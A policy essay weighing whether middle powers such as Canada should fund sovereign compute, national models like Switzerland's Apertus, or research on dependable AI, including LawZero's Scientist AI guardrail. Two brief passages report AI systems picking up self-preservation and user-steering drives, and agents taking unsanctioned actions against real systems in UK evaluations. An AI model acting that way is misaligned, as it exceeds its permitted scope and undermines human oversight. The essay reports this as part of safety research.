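# How middle powers can spend on AI: computing power or research on reliability and interpretability

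## What middle powers are choosing between

Most governments that put public money into artificial intelligence (AI) have far less to spend than the United States, China or the largest American technology companies. They have to choose how much to spend on chips and data centres, on which companies and researchers build and run AI systems; on research that makes the systems more dependable, cheaper to run or easier to understand; and on helping hospitals, ministries and firms to use systems that already exist. Governments disagree about how to divide the money, and many have not yet decided whether to fund the most expensive option, sovereign compute, which is computing power that sits inside a country and runs under its law and control. According to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), over 60 countries have published a national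 AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with money for sovereign compute.

### Which countries count

In AI policy, a middle power is an advanced or large economy, other than the United States and China, that cannot lead in AI alone but wants some control over how AI affects it. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the older, general term means, and writers on AI differ on which countries count. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, defines middle powers as those that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how the world develops, deploys and governs AI.

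*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines middle powers by their position. A middle power hosts no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models of the most capable class, but its market, regional influence or rule-making lets it affect how companies deploy such models. To identify frontier developers, the paper uses the threshold in a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training. At its theoretical peak, one H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take one chip about 3,000 years, or 10,000 chips nearly four months.

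France and Canada are the boundary cases. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their computing power below the Californian threshold. South Korea also has an active model industry. According to its science ministry, a widely used list of notable models has eight Korean entries for 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). A middle power can therefore have its own AI companies, but it lacks one at the frontier.

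### The layers of AI supply

Policy writers usually simplify the AI supply chain to five layers. Energy powers the data centres. Chips do the calculations. Data centres house, cool and connect the chips. Models are the trained programs that run on the chips, and applications are the products people use, such as a tool that drafts a doctor's letters. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, which range from helium to chip design.

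AI sovereignty is a country's ability to use, shape and govern AI on its own terms. It comes in degrees, and a country can have it at one layer, such as chips, and lack it at another, such as models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, but neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan has a frontier developer. In Japan, Noetra, a consortium with government backing and investment from 44 companies and organisations, is building models for robots and factories. Japanese firms have decades of production data in these areas that outsiders cannot easily copy, but Noetra's planned computing cluster will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings notes that this exposes the project to American jurisdiction at the compute layer.

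A country can "have" a layer through what its companies supply or through what happens on its soil, and Liu and Turobov record the two separately. Companies with Swiss headquarters account for nine positions in the chain, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam is nearly the reverse, with one position through its own companies and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link proves that the government controls anything. The AI company DeepMind, for example, grew up in Britain, but Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million.

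Concentration also varies by layer. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Applications are much more widely spread. Germany is strong in manufacturing uses and Estonia in education, and Stanford HAI sees more room for a country to find a niche in applications than in models or compute. No country holds every layer, and Chatham House considers complete self-sufficiency out of reach even for the United States and China, so it is a poor standard for other countries.

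### Compute and models

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Because chips differ in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents before adding them up.

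A model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer passes large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the numbers step by step until the output improves. For a large model, this takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and the developer pays for all of it before the model has any customers. Inference means running the finished model each time somebody uses it. One answer costs little, but the total grows with use. A country that only wants to use AI can budget for inference alone and spread it over many modest machines, whereas a country that wants to train a leading model needs one very large installation.

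A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the label passes to newer models every few months. An open-weight model has parameters that its developer publishes, so anyone with enough hardware can run, study and modify it. Near-frontier Chinese open-weight models cost very little to obtain, which Brookings points out weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Chatham House rates reliance on foreign open models as significantly better for a middle power than reliance on closed ones, though still a dependence. A ministry can keep a model it has downloaded, but the foreign developer decides whether to publish the next one. How much that matters depends on the frontier premium, which is the advantage of the best models over open-weight or other cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a free model from last year will be good enough for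 most purposes.

### The size of the gap

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. British companies received $5.9 billion, French $4.4 billion, Canadian $4.3 billion, German $3.9 billion, South Korean $1.8 billion and Japanese $1.1 billion. Together, these six countries received less than 8% of the American total. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion, but that excludes state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

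Spending on infrastructure is larger still. By October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had told investors to expect combined capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). With a fifth company, the total could reach $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

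National programmes are usually in the low billions of dollars. India's sovereign AI strategy, for example, costs $1.25 billion, which the four American companies spend in about 15 hours. The European Union's tender for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, offers up to €10 billion of public money, which the companies spend in about six days. Not all of the companies' spending goes on AI, and a subsidy meant to attract private investors differs from a corporate budget, but correcting for either would not change the order of magnitude.

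Of the AI compute that reached customers since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* gives the two countries a higher combined share, reporting that they control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Part of the difference may come from counting control instead of location, since American companies own many data centres abroad. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Europe's share is probably around 5%, but that figure deserves less weight than the others because it is an assumption in a projection to 2031, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

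World AI computing capacity has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country that held 1% of it and bought nothing more would hold 0.3% after one year and 0.09% after two. Noetra's cluster, a serious national project, would be 1.6% of Stanford HAI's estimated world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, even on the generous assumption that each of its chips equals ten H100s. The world total will be much larger by the time the cluster runs.

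Whether a shrinking share is a problem depends on what the compute is for. A data centre that runs a health service's software this year can run the same software next year, however much Amazon builds in the meantime. But share matters for a country that hopes to train models near the frontier, because the compute needed to do that rises with the world total. The figures measure who owns the machines and whose law applies to them, so a low share doesn't prove that a country has poor access to compute. A firm in Lyon, for example, can rent American chips by the hour.

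### Reliability, efficiency and interpretability

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should across repeated runs, changed inputs and long tasks. Suppose a tax office's chatbot tells one taxpayer that a home office is deductible and tells another, who words the same question differently, that it is not. Even if the chatbot is right most of the time, it may be useless to the tax office, which cannot tell which taxpayers it has misled. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent and nothing corrects them.

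Efficiency research lowers the compute, energy or data needed to reach a given level of performance. It can let a clinic draft its letters on one machine in a back office instead of renting time in a data centre. The gains can be large. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits careful pruning, de-duplication and curation. However, a small model that matches a large one on familiar tests can still fall behind on unfamiliar work.

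Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank can ask the model for a reason, but the answer may have little to do with how the model reached the decision. An interpretability researcher examines the computations themselves to find out whether, for example, the applicant's postcode led to the rejection.

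"AI safety" overlaps with reliability but is not the same thing. The phrase often refers to severe dangers, and Schwab and colleagues list the usual ones: help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. A reliable model can be dangerous if it gives a terrorist accurate instructions, while an unreliable one can be harmless, such as a translation program that garbles one menu in ten. Both concerns apply to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, because an agent that oversteps its instructions is failing at its job and may also do serious harm. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. An AI security institute (some countries say "safety institute") is a government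 body that tests advanced models and funds or does research on their risks. Assurance is the commercial and regulatory counterpart, and consists of testing, auditing and certification that give users evidence that a system works as claimed.

### Four approaches and three positions

Chatham House describes four approaches open to a middle power. It can specialise, concentrating its money on one or two parts of the supply chain until others depend on it, as they do on ASML. That takes large investment and a correct guess about which parts will matter in ten years. It can align with one superpower in exchange for access, as the United Arab Emirates did when it became the first foreign partner in the American data-centre project Stargate, but this leaves it dependent on that superpower's goodwill. It can share, pooling money and bargaining power with other countries as the European Union does,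 though coordination is slow and difficult. Or it can hedge, combining American, Chinese, European and domestic technology so that it can switch suppliers. Hedging requires engineers and administrators that Japan and Singapore have but many countries lack.

These approaches are mostly about partners, but a finance ministry also has to decide what to spend money on. There are three main positions. Advocates of research on dependable AI want public money to go into reliability, efficiency and interpretability, and would leave the contest over compute to others. This is a form of specialisation, though Chatham House suggests specialising in hardware, chip fabrication, energy or applications instead, and warns that too much emphasis on research can get in the way of deployment. Advocates of building argue that a country without its own compute and models will have to accept whatever terms it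 is offered, so it should acquire both, alone or with partners. Advocates of buying respond that foreign models are good enough and cheap enough, and that the returns come from using them widely. However, foreign suppliers are subject to other governments. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every user.

A government can combine all three options, and to some extent it must, because researchers need compute and a ministry that buys AI needs people who can test it. The dispute is over which option should get additional money.

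## The case for funding research on dependable AI

Much of the argument for putting research first comes from Canada, which has strong universities but no frontier developer. In December 2025, the mathematician Deanna Needell, writing in The Conversation, asked Canada to fund science that makes AI predictable, auditable and efficient. Six months later, the federal government published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy: AI for All*, which promises safe, reliable and sovereign AI. Yilmaz, Needell and four colleagues, who help run Canada's five mathematical institutes, replied in *The Missing Pillar* (2026) that the strategy leaves out the science it depends on.

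### Trust as a mathematical problem

AI for All is mainly a plan to increase AI use, and it acknowledges that people will not adopt technologies they consider dangerous. Yilmaz and colleagues argue that legislation cannot create the missing trust. A doctor needs to know how often a diagnostic system is right, and for which patients, before acting on its output. A regulator cannot approve a self-driving car if nobody can say when it will fail. Yilmaz and colleagues argue that the most stubborn barriers to adoption are gaps in reliability, interpretability, efficiency and safety, "not shortages of compute or enthusiasm", and that the countries that close these gaps first will lead.

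Some of the gaps in AI reliability are mathematical, such as how to tell whether a model's accuracy on test data will carry over to the people it later serves, or how to prove that an agent will stay within set limits. Mathematicians have already supplied guarantees of this kind in a few areas. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every possible input in a range, not just for a sample. Researchers have used it to show that neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions can never issue certain unsafe commands. Differential privacy adds measured random noise to statistics, which lets the US Census Bureau publish tables with a provable limit on what they reveal about any one person. These guarantees are still far from what a chatbot would need. The aircraft networks have only five inputs and a few hundred artificial neurons each, and engineers could define an unsafe command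 exactly, while nobody has an equally exact definition of bad legal advice.

Yilmaz and colleagues also make an economic argument. Developers currently improve capability by using more data, more parameters and more energy, which favours the largest companies. Better theory could reduce the need for these resources, and Canada has a record in this field, since its research institute CIFAR supported work on neural networks from the 1980s, long before that work proved useful. They point out that the American National Science Foundation and Britain's research councils are already setting up programmes in the mathematics of AI. This supports the claim that the subject matters, but it also means that Canada would be competing with larger funders.

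They make three modest requests: dedicated funding for foundational work on trustworthy AI, joint programmes with the national AI institutes, and a role for mathematicians in setting the government's AI strategy. They name no sum, and their own institutes would probably receive some of the money. They also support spending on computing power, calling the strategy's investment in sovereign compute "necessary and welcome".

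Two other Canadian critics share the diagnosis but lean towards a different remedy. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *The Missing Pillar*, argues that the strategy pays for signals of trust instead of trustworthiness. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *AI for All Needs Assurance for All* objects that the strategy makes concrete commitments to compute, large domestic companies and infrastructure, while offering rules and partnerships for trust. A procurement officer still has no way to tell whether a model is safe, fair and reliable enough to buy. Testing and certification could help that officer within a year or two, whereas a new theory of learning might take twenty years.

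### Different hardware and smaller models

In *To secure Canada’s future in AI, we must out-smart, not out-spend*, Valérie Pisano, who heads the Montreal AI institute Mila, argues that Canada will never build the biggest data centres or buy the most chips, and that trying to do so would lead to "permanent dependency". Pisano wants Canada to pursue other kinds of computing: neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain to save energy; edge computing, which processes data on the device that collects it; and quantum computers, which could solve some problems much faster. A federally funded Centre for the Future of Compute would bring this work together with research on energy-efficient software.

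The centre would also house a cluster of cutting-edge GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells, so Pisano's proposal would fund computing power as well as research. Canada would compete on the type of hardware rather than the quantity, and it could lose that contest too. The money would be wasted if quantum machines turned out to have little use in AI, or if Nvidia or Google built the better low-energy chip.

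Chatham House suggests distillation as a cheaper route to efficiency. Developers train a small model to reproduce the behaviour of a large one, which lowers the cost of both training and running a model. Distillation requires a large model to copy, so Chatham House proposes partnerships with companies such as Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek.

Anne Pasek, Jiaqi Wen and Kelly Bronson argue in Policy Options that Canada should leave the race for general-purpose models and occupy a "green and ethical niche". They favour small models built for one task from high-quality data. Such models use less energy and need fewer cutting-edge American chips and cloud services. Relying less on American suppliers matters to them because American law gives the US government access to data on American-owned systems, even when the machines are in Canada. They expect foreign buyers to want AI with no link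 to the American state and military, but do not estimate how many would. They also want firm legal limits, such as a ban on AI that enables discrimination in hiring, and raise the possibility of a state-owned company to provide public compute.

Part of their case is now outdated. They argued that general-purpose models had continually failed to automate skilled service work, but in September 2026 Yilmaz and colleagues mentioned in passing that AI systems prove theorems. The argument for small models now has to rest on cost, energy and control.

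### LawZero and Scientist AI

The largest public bet on this kind of research is LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. Bengio, who founded Mila and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, wants to change how developers train AI. A language model first learns to imitate human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people rate highly, which encourages it to please or steer its users. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

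LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, is a three-stage design built around a Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no stake in what happens next. A forecaster that gains from a particular prediction has a reason to make it even when it is unlikely to be true.

The first stage prepares the data. If a website says that a supplement cures arthritis, the dataset records that the website made this claim on a certain date. "The supplement cures arthritis" becomes a separate statement, whose truth the system has to estimate. The dataset treats only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements as facts. This is meant to make the Predictor treat what people say, including what they say they want, as evidence to explain instead of behaviour to copy.

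In the second stage, engineers train the Predictor. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, it returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. The target is the Bayesian posterior

P<sub>n</sub>(*y* | *x*) = P<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*, D<sub>n</sub>),

which is the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs, P<sub>0</sub>, after taking account of all *n* items in the dataset, D<sub>n</sub>. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the system averages over them. Training never uses information about what happened after somebody acted on an answer. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a system for bringing about particular outcomes.

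The third stage controls what the system releases. The Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if an answer or action goes ahead, *p*, and the probability if the system withholds it, *p*<sub>0</sub>. The guardrail blocks the output when

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − log[*p*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)] > α,

where α is a threshold that the operators choose. If an action would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the left-hand side is about 4.6. A threshold of 2.3, which allows roughly a tenfold rise in the odds, would stop it. Comparing the two cases means that the guardrail does not block an answer merely because harm is likely anyway. The same check could sit on top of another company's AI agent and veto its actions.

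Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. For harmful outputs to pass the guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among the Predictors that training could produce, and training does not favour them.

The proof does not cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or compute, or people who misuse an honest Predictor. It measures safety against what the data could have shown, so it does not rule out hazards that the data gives no hint of. The paper lists what the first stage, data preparation, must achieve, but it gives no working algorithm for it yet, even though the whole argument depends on separating claims from facts across an enormous body of text.

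Private donors paid for LawZero's first year. It started with nearly $30 million from backers including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). A Gates Foundation grant took the total above US$35 million, LawZero reported. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Just over a year earlier, Canada had announced C$1 million for a British-led programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend (Government of Canada, 2025).

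If Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have provided about six-sevenths of the money LawZero has raised. That is slightly awkward for an organisation that became a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that LawZero will open a Berlin office. It will also set up dedicated sovereign compute in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, because it needs computing power to do its research at scale.

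LawZero's eventual product is still undecided. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail for existing models, perhaps with companies such as Cohere, and that a completely new model might follow. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year. At an assumed C$300,000 per person, 100 staff would cost C$30 million a year, a tenth of the government commitment, which would leave a lot of money for hardware.

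### Five premises

Behind these proposals is a common argument with five premises, though no single author uses all of them in the same way.

1. A middle power cannot win the contest over compute.
2. Unreliability limits the use of AI in hospitals, banks and public services.
3. The research that would fix this needs people more than chips.
4. Private developers spend too little on it.
5. The country that pays for it gains something for itself, such as faster adoption, a new industry, international standing or more control over the AI it uses.

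| | 1. Compute contest lost | 2. Unreliability limits use | 3. People over chips | 4. Private underfunding | 5. Gain to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yilmaz and colleagues | Helpful | Essential | Essential | Essential | Adoption, standing |
| Pisano | Essential | Not needed | In conflict | Essential | Industry, control |
| Policy Options | Essential | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Exports, control |
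| Bengio and colleagues | Not needed | Helpful | In conflict | Essential | Needed only by the governments that pay |

The spending figures leave little doubt about the first premise if winning means matching the American companies, but they do not show that a smaller amount of compute is useless. Yilmaz and colleagues could drop the premise, because even a country with plenty of chips would need AI that its hospitals can trust.

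The second premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Patriquin quotes Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at the consultancy KPMG Canada, as saying that the trust gap is widening. Forde argues that people trust bridges because engineers sign the drawings and inspectors check the work, and that AI has no equivalent. Large insurers have also been reluctant to cover losses that AI causes, which is stronger evidence because insurers make their money by pricing risk. Bélisle-Pipon cites figures from the strategy showing that Canadians rank 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI and that only 12% of businesses use it. But Canadians also rank 44th on AI literacy, so firms may be holding back because their staff don't know how to use the tools. Trust surveys also measure opinion, and people can distrust a reliable system or rely on a bad one. Better evidence would come from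 comparing similar hospitals or banks with and without independent assurance about a system, to see whether those with it used the system more.

The variants contradict each other on the third premise, that this research needs people more than chips. A mathematician working on proofs needs a salary and some students. Pisano wants GPUs and quantum computers, while LawZero asked Ottawa for money partly to cover its compute. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said in The Logic that Canada needs its own infrastructure to support safety science. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, puts "foundational AI safety science" first among its recommendations for Europe, but also wants a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, with enough compute to train frontier models. The premise is true of some of this research, and a government would have to check whether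 it applies to each project.

The proposals also differ on which systems Canada should focus on. LawZero wants to supervise the most powerful agents, whoever builds them, while Pasek, Wen and Bronson want Canadians to rely less on those agents. A government could fund both, but if the small models succeeded, Canada itself would have less need for the guardrail.

### Why the state should pay

The usual economic argument for publicly funding research is that it benefits more people than those who pay for it. Suppose a method for detecting cases that a medical model can't handle reliably costs $10 million to develop and would save 50 hospitals $1 million each, for a total of five times its cost. If rivals can copy the method from the published paper, its developer might earn only $5 million and so would not start the work. The problem is worst for the kind of work Yilmaz and colleagues describe,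 because it produces theorems, which can't be patented.

A second problem is that buyers such as hospitals will not pay extra for a dependable system if they cannot tell it from an unreliable one, so developers compete on features that buyers can see. Public money for testing would help even if it produced no new science, because it would let careful developers prove their systems are dependable and charge more for them.

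Neither argument shows how large the shortfall is. The leading American developers employ their own safety and interpretability researchers and have commercial reasons to reduce embarrassing failures. Patriquin cites a market-research firm's forecast that worldwide sales of products for managing AI trust, risk and security will grow nearly 500% to US$21 billion by 2035. Such forecasts deserve caution, but if this one is roughly right, companies will pay for much applied work without public money. The case for public funding is stronger for general methods and independent tests than for products, and it needs evidence on what developers already fund.

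The fourth premise is also in tension with the fifth. If the results spread freely, firms will underinvest, but so will countries, because a bank in Frankfurt or Chicago can use a Canadian theorem as easily as a bank in Toronto. If Canada can keep the gains at home, a company could probably have kept them too. An advocate therefore has to name a benefit that stays in the country even when the results spread. Possible examples are trained researchers and public officials who know how to test an AI system before they buy it.

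Leicht, a policy writer, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that governments are losing patience with projects that serve the world before the nation, and that no middle power wants to "bankroll tech that lets US AI development speed ahead". Canada and Germany have since offered up to C$300 million to an organisation that describes its goal as "safe AI for humanity", so such projects have more political appeal than Leicht suggested. Still, Solomon defended the grant largely as an investment in Canada's sovereign AI capacity.

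### The long-shot objection

Leicht (2026) also objects, in *The Moonshot*, that projects such as LawZero and another laboratory, Ami, are "long shots". They reflect the hope that a middle power can find a new approach to AI that doesn't need American quantities of compute. They may find nothing, and what they find may not compete on the tasks that matter most. If a better approach exists, a developer with far more compute and talent will probably find it first.

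Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that searching for new methods itself takes compute, because researchers have to test many ideas at a realistic scale. It adds that whatever they discover will probably need large infrastructure before it has strategic value, and that the leading laboratories are not stuck with one method, since they have repeatedly introduced new ones while keeping their lead. LawZero's own plans support the point about infrastructure, since it was looking for a data centre a year after its launch.

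Most of this research does not have to outdo the leading AI companies to be useful. A method that shows when a model's answers can be trusted is useful whichever company builds the model, although some methods require access to the model's internal workings, which the developer of a closed model can refuse. If an American laboratory finds the method first and publishes it, Canadian hospitals still benefit. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, told Patriquin that if rival models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles". That outcome might disappoint a finance minister who had counted on the research to create a new industry.

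A second reply concerns incentives. A rich laboratory will probably find a better method first if it is looking for one, but its customers are paying for agents that get things done, so it may not look very hard for a system that has no goals and sometimes declines to answer. LawZero's training rules exclude rewards for achieving outcomes in the world, which are a natural way to train commercial agents. Public money is therefore more likely to pay for work that nobody else does. That does not make the work more likely to succeed, and if the idea worked, a large developer could adopt it within months.

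The objection therefore applies more to some variants than to others. It is strongest against Pisano's hardware centre, because the centre's product would have to beat those of the world's richest chip designers in the market. It also applies to LawZero if LawZero tries to build a rival to ChatGPT, but much less if it builds a guardrail. It barely applies to the mathematicians, because they never promised a shortcut to the frontier. Leicht accepts that bets on new approaches belong in a broad portfolio, but thinks they don't meet the needs of a government that has decided it must own a frontier model. Only one method has ever produced such a model, and it takes an enormous amount of compute.

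## The case for building compute and models, alone or jointly

Those who want middle powers to build their own compute and models disagree about how far to go. Some propose that a country pay for its own data centres and train a model that stays somewhat behind the frontier. Others propose a more expensive plan, in which several countries pool their money and try to reach the frontier together.

### Reasons to build at home

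Data in a domestic data centre stays under domestic law if a domestic organisation also runs the machines. A hospital can then use AI on patient records without worrying that a foreign court could demand them. The machines also keep running if another government orders its companies to cut off customers abroad. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 made that possibility harder to dismiss.

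Researchers and small firms can't get enough computing time. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen (2024), in *Can Canada Compute?*, calculated that all of Canada's supercomputers, working together, would have needed about 100 days to train GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The five university machines alone would have needed six months, and a single American public machine less than four days. Canadian companies mostly rented from American cloud providers, and at many AI firms computing accounted for up to half of annual capital spending. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen warned that the shortage was pushing researchers and firms towards other countries.

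These reasons do not all justify the same purchase. If the problem is price, a government can subsidise time on rented machines or buy it in bulk with its trade partners. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen list both options alongside building supercomputers at home. Only domestic machines help against foreign laws and cut-offs, but Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen, who want Canada to have much more compute, accept that complete sovereignty over it "may not be worth the cost".

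### A model to fall back on

A country with its own chips still has to decide what to run on them. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues, as an exercise, for building a national model. Its writer had earlier helped to reject that idea while working on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of taxpayers' money.

The case for building starts from competition. A country needs models about as good as its rivals' for national defence and in markets where a small lead grows into a large one, though older models are good enough for many other purposes. It cannot count on getting competitive models from the United States, which has begun to treat access as a diplomatic favour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos model. Open-weight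 models are not a safe long-term plan either. Developers may stop publishing them, as Alibaba did with two models in its popular Qwen series. Chinese models may also contain hidden behaviour that testers cannot reliably find, which rules them out for the defence work where capability matters most. American open models are easier to trust, but companies keep them weaker than the models they sell.

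The essayist therefore recommends that each country set up a state-backed laboratory, supported by domestic companies, to build the best open model it can. Countries would still use American frontier models as their first choice and keep the national model as an "always-on fallback" when Washington cuts or limits access. Having a decent alternative would also help them refuse a bad price in negotiations. Domestic companies and security services could train the national model further on data they would never send abroad.

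The historical example is South Korean steel, which shows that a country can create an advantage it does not start with. In 1969, the World Bank advised South Korea to concentrate on machinery instead of steel, because the country had no iron ore, a small home market and a very efficient Japanese competitor nearby. South Korea built its steel mill anyway. By 1985, the costs of its steel company, POSCO, were lower than those of Japan's Nippon Steel and about a third of those of US Steel. But the example makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because it is one success from a long history of industrial policy, and a steel mill stays useful for decades, while a model falls behind within months.

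Leicht thinks a second-rate fallback model will not help a country if the United States restricts its best models and those models decide economic and military contests. If the United States does not restrict them, Leicht thinks the country may as well import them. But Washington could restrict access only partly, or for a few weeks, and a tax office that loses its American model for a month needs something that works, even if it is not the best. Leicht does accept that fallback models weaken American developers' bargaining power, and would encourage such models as ordinary economic policy.

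A more serious objection to building a national model is that every country with some chips already has a fallback. A tax office, for example, could run a downloaded Chinese or American model on domestic machines today. A national model would help only if the office could not trust the foreign one or if developers stopped publishing new models. The need for a fallback is therefore a much stronger argument for domestic compute than for a domestic model.

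### What Switzerland built

Switzerland already has an unusually well-documented national model, Apertus. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, so other researchers can check every step. The model comes in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, from 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. It excluded web pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, including pages collected before the owners objected.

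Training the larger version took about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a fifteenth of California's threshold for a frontier developer. The team used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 advanced Nvidia chips in Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, for about 6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $18 million. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed over 10 million chip-hours to the whole programme, and the board that oversees the two universities added money.

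Alps also runs weather and climate models, and nobody had used it for a training job of this size. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong. Thousands of chips reading the training data at once overloaded the storage system, so engineers moved the data to faster disks. When researchers checked which websites had opted out, their traffic looked so much like a cyberattack that internet providers raised the alarm. Switzerland now has engineers who know how to solve such problems, which is part of what advocates of building mean by keeping talent.

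The results were uneven. The table shows percentage scores from the team's own tests for the larger Apertus and three other open models: Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, many languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Exam questions, many languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
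| Exam questions, English | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short computer programs | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |

Apertus scored slightly higher than models from Meta and Alibaba on common sense in many languages, but only about half as high in mathematics, and those models were not at the frontier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues partly blame a missing stage of training, in which developers reward a model for correct solutions to mathematical and coding problems. OLMo 2 is equally open and has less than half as many parameters, yet it did better in mathematics and English exams, so openness alone does not explain the gap.

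Federico Magnolfi works for Artificialy, a company in the Swiss canton of Ticino that builds products on Apertus. Magnolfi estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch, as Swissinfo reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

CSCS (2026) announced a second version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026. It is the original model trained further, on another 2 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter version, according to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. It can also process images and audio and, if the user chooses, reason before answering. The team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

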